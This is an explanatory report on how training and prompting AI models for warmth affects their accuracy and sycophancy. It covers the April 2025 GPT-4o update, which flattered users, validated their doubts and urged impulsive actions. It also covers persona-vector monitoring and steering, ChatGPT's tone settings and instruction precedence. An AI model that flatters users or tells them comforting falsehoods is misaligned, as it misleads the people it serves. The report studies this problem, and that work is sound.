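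Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran this control on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt a larger version of the ShareGPT dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. The table shows the change in percentage points from each model before this training, on questions from the same four sources. MASK, the source of the conspiracy questions, here measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true.

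| Test | Llama, neutral | Llama, warm | Qwen, neutral | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, neutral | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| MASK honesty | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

The warm version did worse than the neutral one in only four of the twelve comparisons. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tests. ShareGPT consists of long, rambling chats, while the tests consist of single questions with definite answers. Training on such chats may make a model worse at answering those questions, whatever its tone.

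This is good evidence that some of the damage in small models comes from fine-tuning itself. It fits the earlier study, in which only the smallest model lost general knowledge. But it doesn't show that the same is true of GPT-4o or a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Training those models to be colder on the same conversations didn't harm them.

The two studies also used different question formats. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-form answers, which give a model more opportunity to humour the user. The newer study's sycophancy test could not have shown much increase, because the models already agreed with the user at least 93% of the time before warmth training.

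General damage also doesn't easily explain the effect of sadness. If a damaged model were just easier to distract with an irrelevant sentence, angry and happy sentences should have widened the gap too. Warmth probably adds errors of its own in the larger models, particularly when a user seems to need comfort, but measuring how many would require a neutral control on those models.

### Asking for warmth in the prompt

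Prompting helps separate the other two explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues put the rewriting instructions into a system prompt for three of the original models, without fine-tuning them. Accuracy again tended to fall, although the effect was smaller and less consistent. When users stated wrong beliefs, it fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama. These models never trained on the rewritten replies, so flaws in those replies can't have caused the drop. The link between warmth and agreement must therefore exist to some extent before fine-tuning, though the experiment can't show whether it comes from human writing or earlier training on human ratings.

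Shi and colleagues found that the effect of a warm prompt varied with the model and the task. As they made the prompt for GPT-4o mini warmer, its accuracy in school mathematics fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6%. The earlier study's warmth prompt cut the model's TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same prompt halved Llama 3.1 8B's medical reasoning score but raised its mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt encouraged the model to work more carefully. A prompt that asked for warmth only when the user's message was emotional avoided most of the losses on GPT-4o mini.

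In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and asked them to agree with thousands of opinions. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed more often, with a correlation as high as 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B. But that model agreed 36% of the time with no persona and 5% on average with one, so a friendly persona can be more sycophantic than a gruff one and still less sycophantic than the model's default. Many of the opinions had no correct answer, so these results concern agreement more than accuracy.

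### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An attempt to improve a chatbot's manner led to a well-known case of sycophancy in a product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update included changes meant to make the default personality feel "more intuitive and effective", but the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

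OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published a few days later, describes a model that not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A user who wanted to do something rash might therefore have received different advice as well as a friendlier tone.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Users seem to reward agreement. In a study in *Science*, people who received overly agreeable advice became more convinced that they were right, and still preferred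 the agreeable models (Stanford, 2026).

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had no launch test for. It decided to release the update based on the evaluations and user tests. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to delay launches over personality problems if necessary.

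The case is weaker evidence than the Oxford experiment that warmth itself causes sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the new signal directly rewarded the model for users' approval. Rewarding approval could have produced both the friendlier tone and the bad advice without one causing the other. The case does show that people who evaluate a model's manner can notice something wrong and still mistake it for a matter of taste.

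### Persona vectors

Developers might catch such a change earlier by measuring it inside the model. Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to invent facts. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues describe how to compute one in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026). A model answers questions under instructions to display the trait, then under instructions to do the opposite, and a judge removes answers that don't comply. As with the tone vectors, the persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers.

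To monitor training, a developer can record the model's average activation on the same questions before training (h₀) and after some of it (h₁), then calculate how far it has moved along the vector:

shift = (h₁ − h₀) · v ÷ ‖v‖

Suppose v is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the activation moves by (1, 2), from (1, 1) to (2, 3). The shift in the direction of the trait is (1 × 3 + 2 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2.2. A move from (1, 1) to (5, −2) is more than twice as long but gives a shift of 0, because it is at right angles to v. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a system that tracks several traits this way at every saved stage of training. The system reads activations instead of judging written answers, which can depend on how a model behaves in tests.

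Persona vectors can also limit the change. In "preventative steering", the developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training, then removes it afterwards. The idea is that the vector already supplies the trait, so training on the data does less to build it into the weights.

Grant and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on malicious answers, such as advice to wear somebody down by making them doubt their own reality. A judge scored the trained model's malice from 0 to 100. The model scored 91.7 without protection and 33.3 with preventative steering. On milder training data, steering lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same size hardly helped, so the direction matters. The researchers found that adding the right vector reversed the shift that training would otherwise have caused along that direction, but this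 explained only part of the protection.

Protection also weakened a harmless habit. When all the malicious answers were also in capital letters, the unprotected model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. Steering strong enough to reduce the malice score from 91.9 to 37.5 also reduced the share of text in capitals to 50.8%, even though the vector was unrelated to capitalization.

Steering against sycophancy has given mixed results. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on sycophantic answers, which raised their sycophancy scores to at least 89%. At the strongest setting, preventative steering lowered these to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B, 60% for Qwen2.5-7B and 76% for Qwen2.5-14B. The models kept their general knowledge, but their willingness to refuse harmful requests changed. On one test, attacks on Llama succeeded 11.9%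 of the time instead of 8.2%, while another test showed a slight improvement. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

A developer could in principle teach a model warmth without deference by adding the sycophancy vector while training it on warm replies. Neither study tried this. The experiment with capital letters suggests that the model might also learn less warmth, and this problem would be worse if warmth and compliance lie in similar directions. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a large overlap between the two in Llama 3.1 8B but little in Mistral and Qwen, so the severity of the problem may depend on the model.

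### Whether a model can be both warm and accurate

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer reduces its accuracy. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

Such training would need knowledge and deference to be separable inside a model, and some evidence suggests they are. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) disabled a small set of components in Gemma-2-2B that carry a signal that a statement is wrong. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy on factual questions only moved from 69% to 70%. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) disabled components that carry the user's opinion, which reduced sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. Neither experiment changed the models' tone.

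Shi and colleagues tried to train for both. They made a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, which should reduce the mismatch they blamed for the earlier losses. One version used warm replies throughout. The other used a direct tone for mathematics, logic and law, a firm one for messages that invited agreement, a professional one for medicine and safety, and a warm one only for emotional support.

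When all the training replies were warm, scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA fell by at most 3 points for all three models. This supports the claim that better training data can prevent most of the factual errors. But honesty scores on MASK fell by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen. When the tones varied, they fell by 8 points for Llama and 6 for DeepSeek, and rose by 20 for Qwen. So universal warmth seems to have made the models less honest under pressure, even with data that suited the tests. Llama also remained sycophantic with the varied tones, resisting the user's view in only 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%.

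The models trained on this dataset also gained less warmth by one measure. On a test that scores replies to counselling questions from 1 to 5, this training raised Llama's score by 0.14, compared with 0.81 for the warm ShareGPT training. The improvement in accuracy may therefore have come partly from changing the models less. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* reports a more encouraging result, with higher warmth and better safety on every model tested, but a modest fall on MMLU.

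Companies have reported both the trade-off and progress in reducing it. OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier in August 2025 and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy (Dataconomy, 2025). Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company hadn't explained how new touches such as "Good question" differed from sycophancy. Anthropic tested whether its Claude 4.5 models would change course when given older conversations in which a Claude model might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off with warmth, since it had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive.

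Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a more targeted attempt. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of real conversations about personal decisions but in 25% of those about relationships, where people argued with it more. Anthropic built training scenarios from the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy, and Opus 4.7's rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. The company warns that many other things changed between the two models, and it didn't report whether Opus 4.7 was also less warm.

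Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, measured both qualities in eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A simulated user pressured each model over five messages. In one example, the user's friends have humiliated them for believing the Earth is flat, so they need both correction and sympathy. A judge model scored sycophancy separately from failures to acknowledge the user's feelings. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so single-question tests like those in the Oxford study would miss most of them.

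Telling the models to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic but colder. Gemini's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, but the rate at which it failed to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 5% to 42%. With a third prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, Gemini's sycophancy rate was 25% and it had almost no such failures. The three other models tested with this prompt improved in the same way, though all four were still 5 to 18 percentage points more sycophantic than with the accuracy-first prompt. The researchers had tuned the third prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

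## ChatGPT's tone settings and the rules on who may change them

Few people who want a warmer or blunter chatbot will write and tune a prompt like the ones in *FIGS*. As of late 2026, ChatGPT users can instead choose one of seven personalities and adjust four features of style from a menu. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out how far these settings and other requests may change an answer.

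### The complaints that led to the controls

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold and formal. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users and, about a week after the launch, made GPT-5 friendlier. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that users found GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, oddly overfamiliar.

No single default could have satisfied both groups. GPT-5 had launched with a few preset personalities, and OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky with GPT-5.1. About a month later, on 19 December, it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* presented these controls as welcome news for anyone who found ChatGPT "rude or sassy".

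OpenAI also changed the default style of its standard models five times between January and May 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The first change made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and the second, less than three weeks later, made it more measured. Later updates cut caveats, long bulleted answers and teasers such as "You'll never believe…". A user's request for more warmth is therefore relative to a default that OpenAI changes every few weeks.

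### Seven personalities and four characteristics

OpenAI describes a personality as the style and tone ChatGPT uses in its responses. Choosing a personality isn't supposed to affect what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows.

| Personality | Voice | Habits of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Clear and neutral | None specified |
| Professional | Formal and precise | Clear structure, with jargon where it suits the field |
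| Friendly | Warm and chatty | Points out trade-offs and sometimes asks a clarifying question |
| Candid | Direct but encouraging | Identifies risks and gaps, then suggests next steps |
| Quirky | Playful | Uses metaphors, stories and thought experiments |
| Efficient | Concise and plain | Gives the answer first, then brief reasoning |
| Cynical | Sarcastic and dry | Teases, but gives practical advice |

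The last column mostly describes intellectual style. A user who picks Candid for its plain speech also gets a model that looks for weaknesses in a plan, so choosing a personality changes several attributes at once.

The four characteristics are narrower, and a user can set each to More, Default or Less. This gives 81 combinations for each personality and 567 in all. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that less warmth should make the tone more neutral while keeping "the same response length and completeness". In Chang and colleagues' terms, OpenAI wants a change along one dimension without side effects.

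OpenAI's own examples don't quite achieve this. The warmer answer to a request for job interview tips recommends preparing a few strong stories, practising out loud and showing curiosity about the team. The less warm answer adds researching the company and confirming the logistics, so a user who chose the warmer tone would miss two useful pieces of advice.

The examples for the personalities also differ in substance. When a user asks whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, the Default answer begins "Technically… maybe" and the Candid answer begins "Short answer: not really". In the Quirky answer about ants that farm fungi, they did so "while dinosaurs were still wandering around". This is doubtful, because biologists' recent estimates put the start of ant farming at about the time the dinosaurs died out. The examples suggest that a playful tone can introduce doubtful claims,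 although they are only illustrations and a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

### How the settings combine

A new personality applies to every chat, including existing ones, while a characteristic applies to the current chat and new ones. Both work alongside custom instructions (standing requests in the user's own words) and saved memories (facts and preferences ChatGPT has kept from earlier conversations).

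When a user's requests about tone conflict, the more specific one tends to take precedence. For example, OpenAI says that a preference for serious, professional replies in a user's saved memories may weaken or override the traits of the chosen personality, as may an instruction in the conversation. However, OpenAI doesn't give a complete order of precedence. It doesn't say in its help pages what happens when a user chooses Friendly and then sets warmth to Less.

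A personality also isn't meant to affect everything ChatGPT writes. If a user with the Cynical setting asks for a résumé or an email to a landlord, the draft should suit its purpose, without the assistant's usual sarcasm. OpenAI recommends the same rule to developers in *Shaping your agent's personality*, which includes a sample prompt telling the model not to force its personality onto written work automatically.

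### Which instructions win

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it around underlying values because models now have to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The five values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

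The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found that the chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of instructions, was fundamentally the same. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) sets out its five levels. When two instructions conflict, the higher-level one applies, or the later one if both are at the same level.

| Level | Who gives the instruction | Example |
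|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec | No persona may help someone build a biological weapon |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with a user's age |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model | "Always reply in a formal tone" |
| User | The person in the conversation | "Explain it with jokes" |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | Avoid swearing |

OpenAI can set its defaults at any of these levels, and the level determines what it takes to change them. Context alone can change a guideline-level default. For example, if a user asks for a realistic pirate, the pirate may swear even though the user never mentioned swearing. Changing a user-level default requires an explicit instruction.

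OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lets context change a model's tone and style, but requires an explicit request to change its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. Requiring a request keeps the change visible, so that the model's stance on facts doesn't "quietly drift based on vibes". If a user writes a furious message calling their sister a thief, the model can reply more soothingly without being asked, but it shouldn't agree with the accusation just because the user is angry.

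OpenAI also promises that customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products should never override anything above guideline level. So ChatGPT still shouldn't tell a comforting falsehood when a user sets warmth to More. Custom instructions are harder to judge because they are a form of customisation but can also contain an explicit request, such as "always take my side". Such a request looks like the kind that can override a user-level default, so the two rules seem to conflict.

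The October update also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, so the model now has to infer more of the appropriate style itself. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a section on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

Mowshowitz objects to part of this change. OpenAI cut back passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, which he considers matters of character, and he would have given them more authority. With less guidance on style, users who dislike a new tone will also find it harder to tell whether OpenAI intended it. OpenAI argued in March that a public text helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

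### A formal tutor, some jokes and a weak essay

Suppose a college builds an essay-feedback service on one of OpenAI's models, with a system prompt that requires a formal voice. A student submits an essay whose main claim is unsupported and asks for the feedback as a series of jokes.

The college's instruction has developer authority and the student's has user authority, so the reply should stay formal. Some humour may still be allowed, because the model is supposed to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording. A dry remark about the essay's eleven rhetorical questions might be acceptable, but a string of puns would not. The student's request would have been enough if the college had given no instruction about tone, whereas a ban on jokes would have ruled out even the dry remark.

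OpenAI tests its models on a similar conflict. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe a test in which a developer limits a bot to one haiku per response and a user asks for three to choose from. The model passes only if it replies with one haiku.

The student then writes, "Tell me it's brilliant." This request is about content as well as tone, and the college's instruction doesn't settle it, because praise can be formal. The relevant defaults concern honesty and flattery. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" and "Do not lie" at user level in the February 2025 version, so the student could override them with an explicit request, at least on a literal reading.

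If the student asks for a pep talk or a parody of a gushing review, the model can write one, since nobody will mistake it for an assessment. OpenAI similarly treats a request to be roasted as a good reason to set aside a default against abuse. But if the student is sincerely asking whether the essay is ready to hand in, "brilliant" is a false answer. OpenAI wants its models to be polite without telling white lies that amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interests. False praise would also go against the spirit of the college's instructions, since the service is meant to give students feedback.

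A good reply might be, "The opening is clear and the subject is well chosen. The central claim still needs evidence, and I would add some before submitting." This is formal and fairly kind, and the student learns what is wrong with the essay.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also ranks the people Claude works for. Anthropic comes first, then the businesses that build on Claude, then users, though the order isn't strict. A business can give Claude another name and personality, and a user can ask for crude language or harsh feedback. Anthropic wants Claude to adapt its tone readily, like a good actor who plays many parts while keeping the same values and personality.

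Honesty is part of what stays the same when the tone changes. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. The rule covers only sincere statements, so a persuasive essay or a role-play the user has set up doesn't count as lying.

Both companies would therefore probably accept the parody of a gushing review and reject false praise in answer to a real question. They differ more clearly over a standing request such as "From now on, always tell me my writing is excellent, even when it isn't." OpenAI treats honesty as a default that an explicit instruction can change, so ChatGPT could arguably comply. Claude could play along with an obvious game, but it shouldn't offer the praise as its real opinion.

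Mowshowitz says that, more broadly, OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, and thinks the October update widened this difference. The difference has limits, since Anthropic has offered preset writing styles in Claude since 2024 and OpenAI has rules that no user can change.

### User control against a fixed character

One argument for giving users wide control is that their needs differ greatly. Complaints about GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 showed that some people find small talk from a machine irritating, while others find its absence hostile. OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as possible at guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. Steerable pluralism rests on the same reasoning. Another argument is that even if users can't change a model's character, the company may still change it in the next update.

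The case for a stable character is that people sometimes want a manner that isn't good for them. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, warmth training reduced accuracy most when users said they were sad, and those users may be the most likely to choose a warmer setting. A menu makes this worse in one respect, because people choose a setting in one mood and keep it in another. Someone might pick Cynical for fun and still have it on months later, when they write about a death in the family.

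OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. In October 2025 OpenAI also added a root-level section that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, including when they regard it as a companion. Users can still ask for affection within these limits.

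The disagreement depends largely on whether a model's tone can, in practice, be changed without changing its candour. If it can, a company can let users choose the tone and keep the candour fixed, which is roughly what both documents aim for. The experiments on warmth suggest that the two can largely be separated, with effort. A company can easily defend offering a warmth menu as long as it checks what else the settings change.

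### Whether a tone lasts through a long conversation

A user who sets a tone expects it to last throughout a conversation. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this. The researchers gave pairs of chatbots different system prompts, had them talk to each other, and checked at intervals whether each bot still followed its own prompt. They found significant drift within eight rounds, which they attributed to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. As the conversation grew, the model gave less weight to the instructions at the start.

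Those models are now old, but newer ones drift too. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave personas to seven models and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds, inserting standard test questions at different points to compare each model's early and late answers. The models became less faithful to their personas as the dialogues went on, particularly when they also had a task to complete, and their answers came to resemble those of a model with no persona. If ChatGPT drifts the same way, a Quirky assistant would gradually turn back into the default one.

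Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked the internal activations of three open models during simulated conversations. The models stayed close to their default assistant character when they helped with code, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. The experiment did not test tones requested by users, but it is relevant to the argument about vulnerable users because the default character was least stable in conversations where people disclosed distress.

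A larger study, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), took complete instructions for six kinds of task and revealed them to 15 models a piece at a time. Average performance was 39% lower than when the models received everything in one message. The models often made assumptions early and then failed to recover from them. The study measured task performance and didn't test tone, but someone who builds up a style through a series of corrections ("shorter", "less jolly", "but not rude") may have similar trouble.

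In ChatGPT, an early request can also disappear. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software cuts it down, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts remain. A tone requested in the first message could therefore be lost. A personality setting is probably safer, since at least one personality worked through a system prompt, but the experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that its effect may still weaken.

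### What OpenAI has published about its settings

OpenAI's main published evidence concerns the Model Spec as a whole. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short test conversations with the help of models, covering 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
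| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |

The grader was also the model with the highest score, so it may have favoured answers like its own. The older models are at a disadvantage because OpenAI trained them before it wrote some of the rules. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that the test gives only a rough picture of any particular rule, since it has fewer than three conversations for each point. They used simple, everyday requests and list longer conversations among their next steps. They published these results in March 2026, before GPT-6 and the current Spec.

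The results cover personality and tone, among much else, but Guo and Wolfe don't break them down by ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how reliably readers can tell More warmth from Default, how long a setting lasts, or whether accuracy and sycophancy change with it. The last question matters most because Shi and colleagues found that a warm prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy in mathematics, so a menu that OpenAI says changes the "vibe" may also change the accuracy of the answers. The only independent trial of the menu is informal. A journalist used it for a weekend for TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* and found that the settings took effect at once and worked as described.

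The most detailed evidence OpenAI has released about a ChatGPT personality concerns a fault in Nerdy, whose system prompt called for a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. After GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and OpenAI eventually traced the habit to Nerdy. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which made mentions about 78 times as frequent per response as under all the other settings combined.

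The system prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to teach its models the Nerdy style, and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for that style was higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for answers to the same problem without them. During training, these mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt as in responses with it. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit further because it reused some of the models' own answers as examples.

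OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never offered Nerdy, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool.
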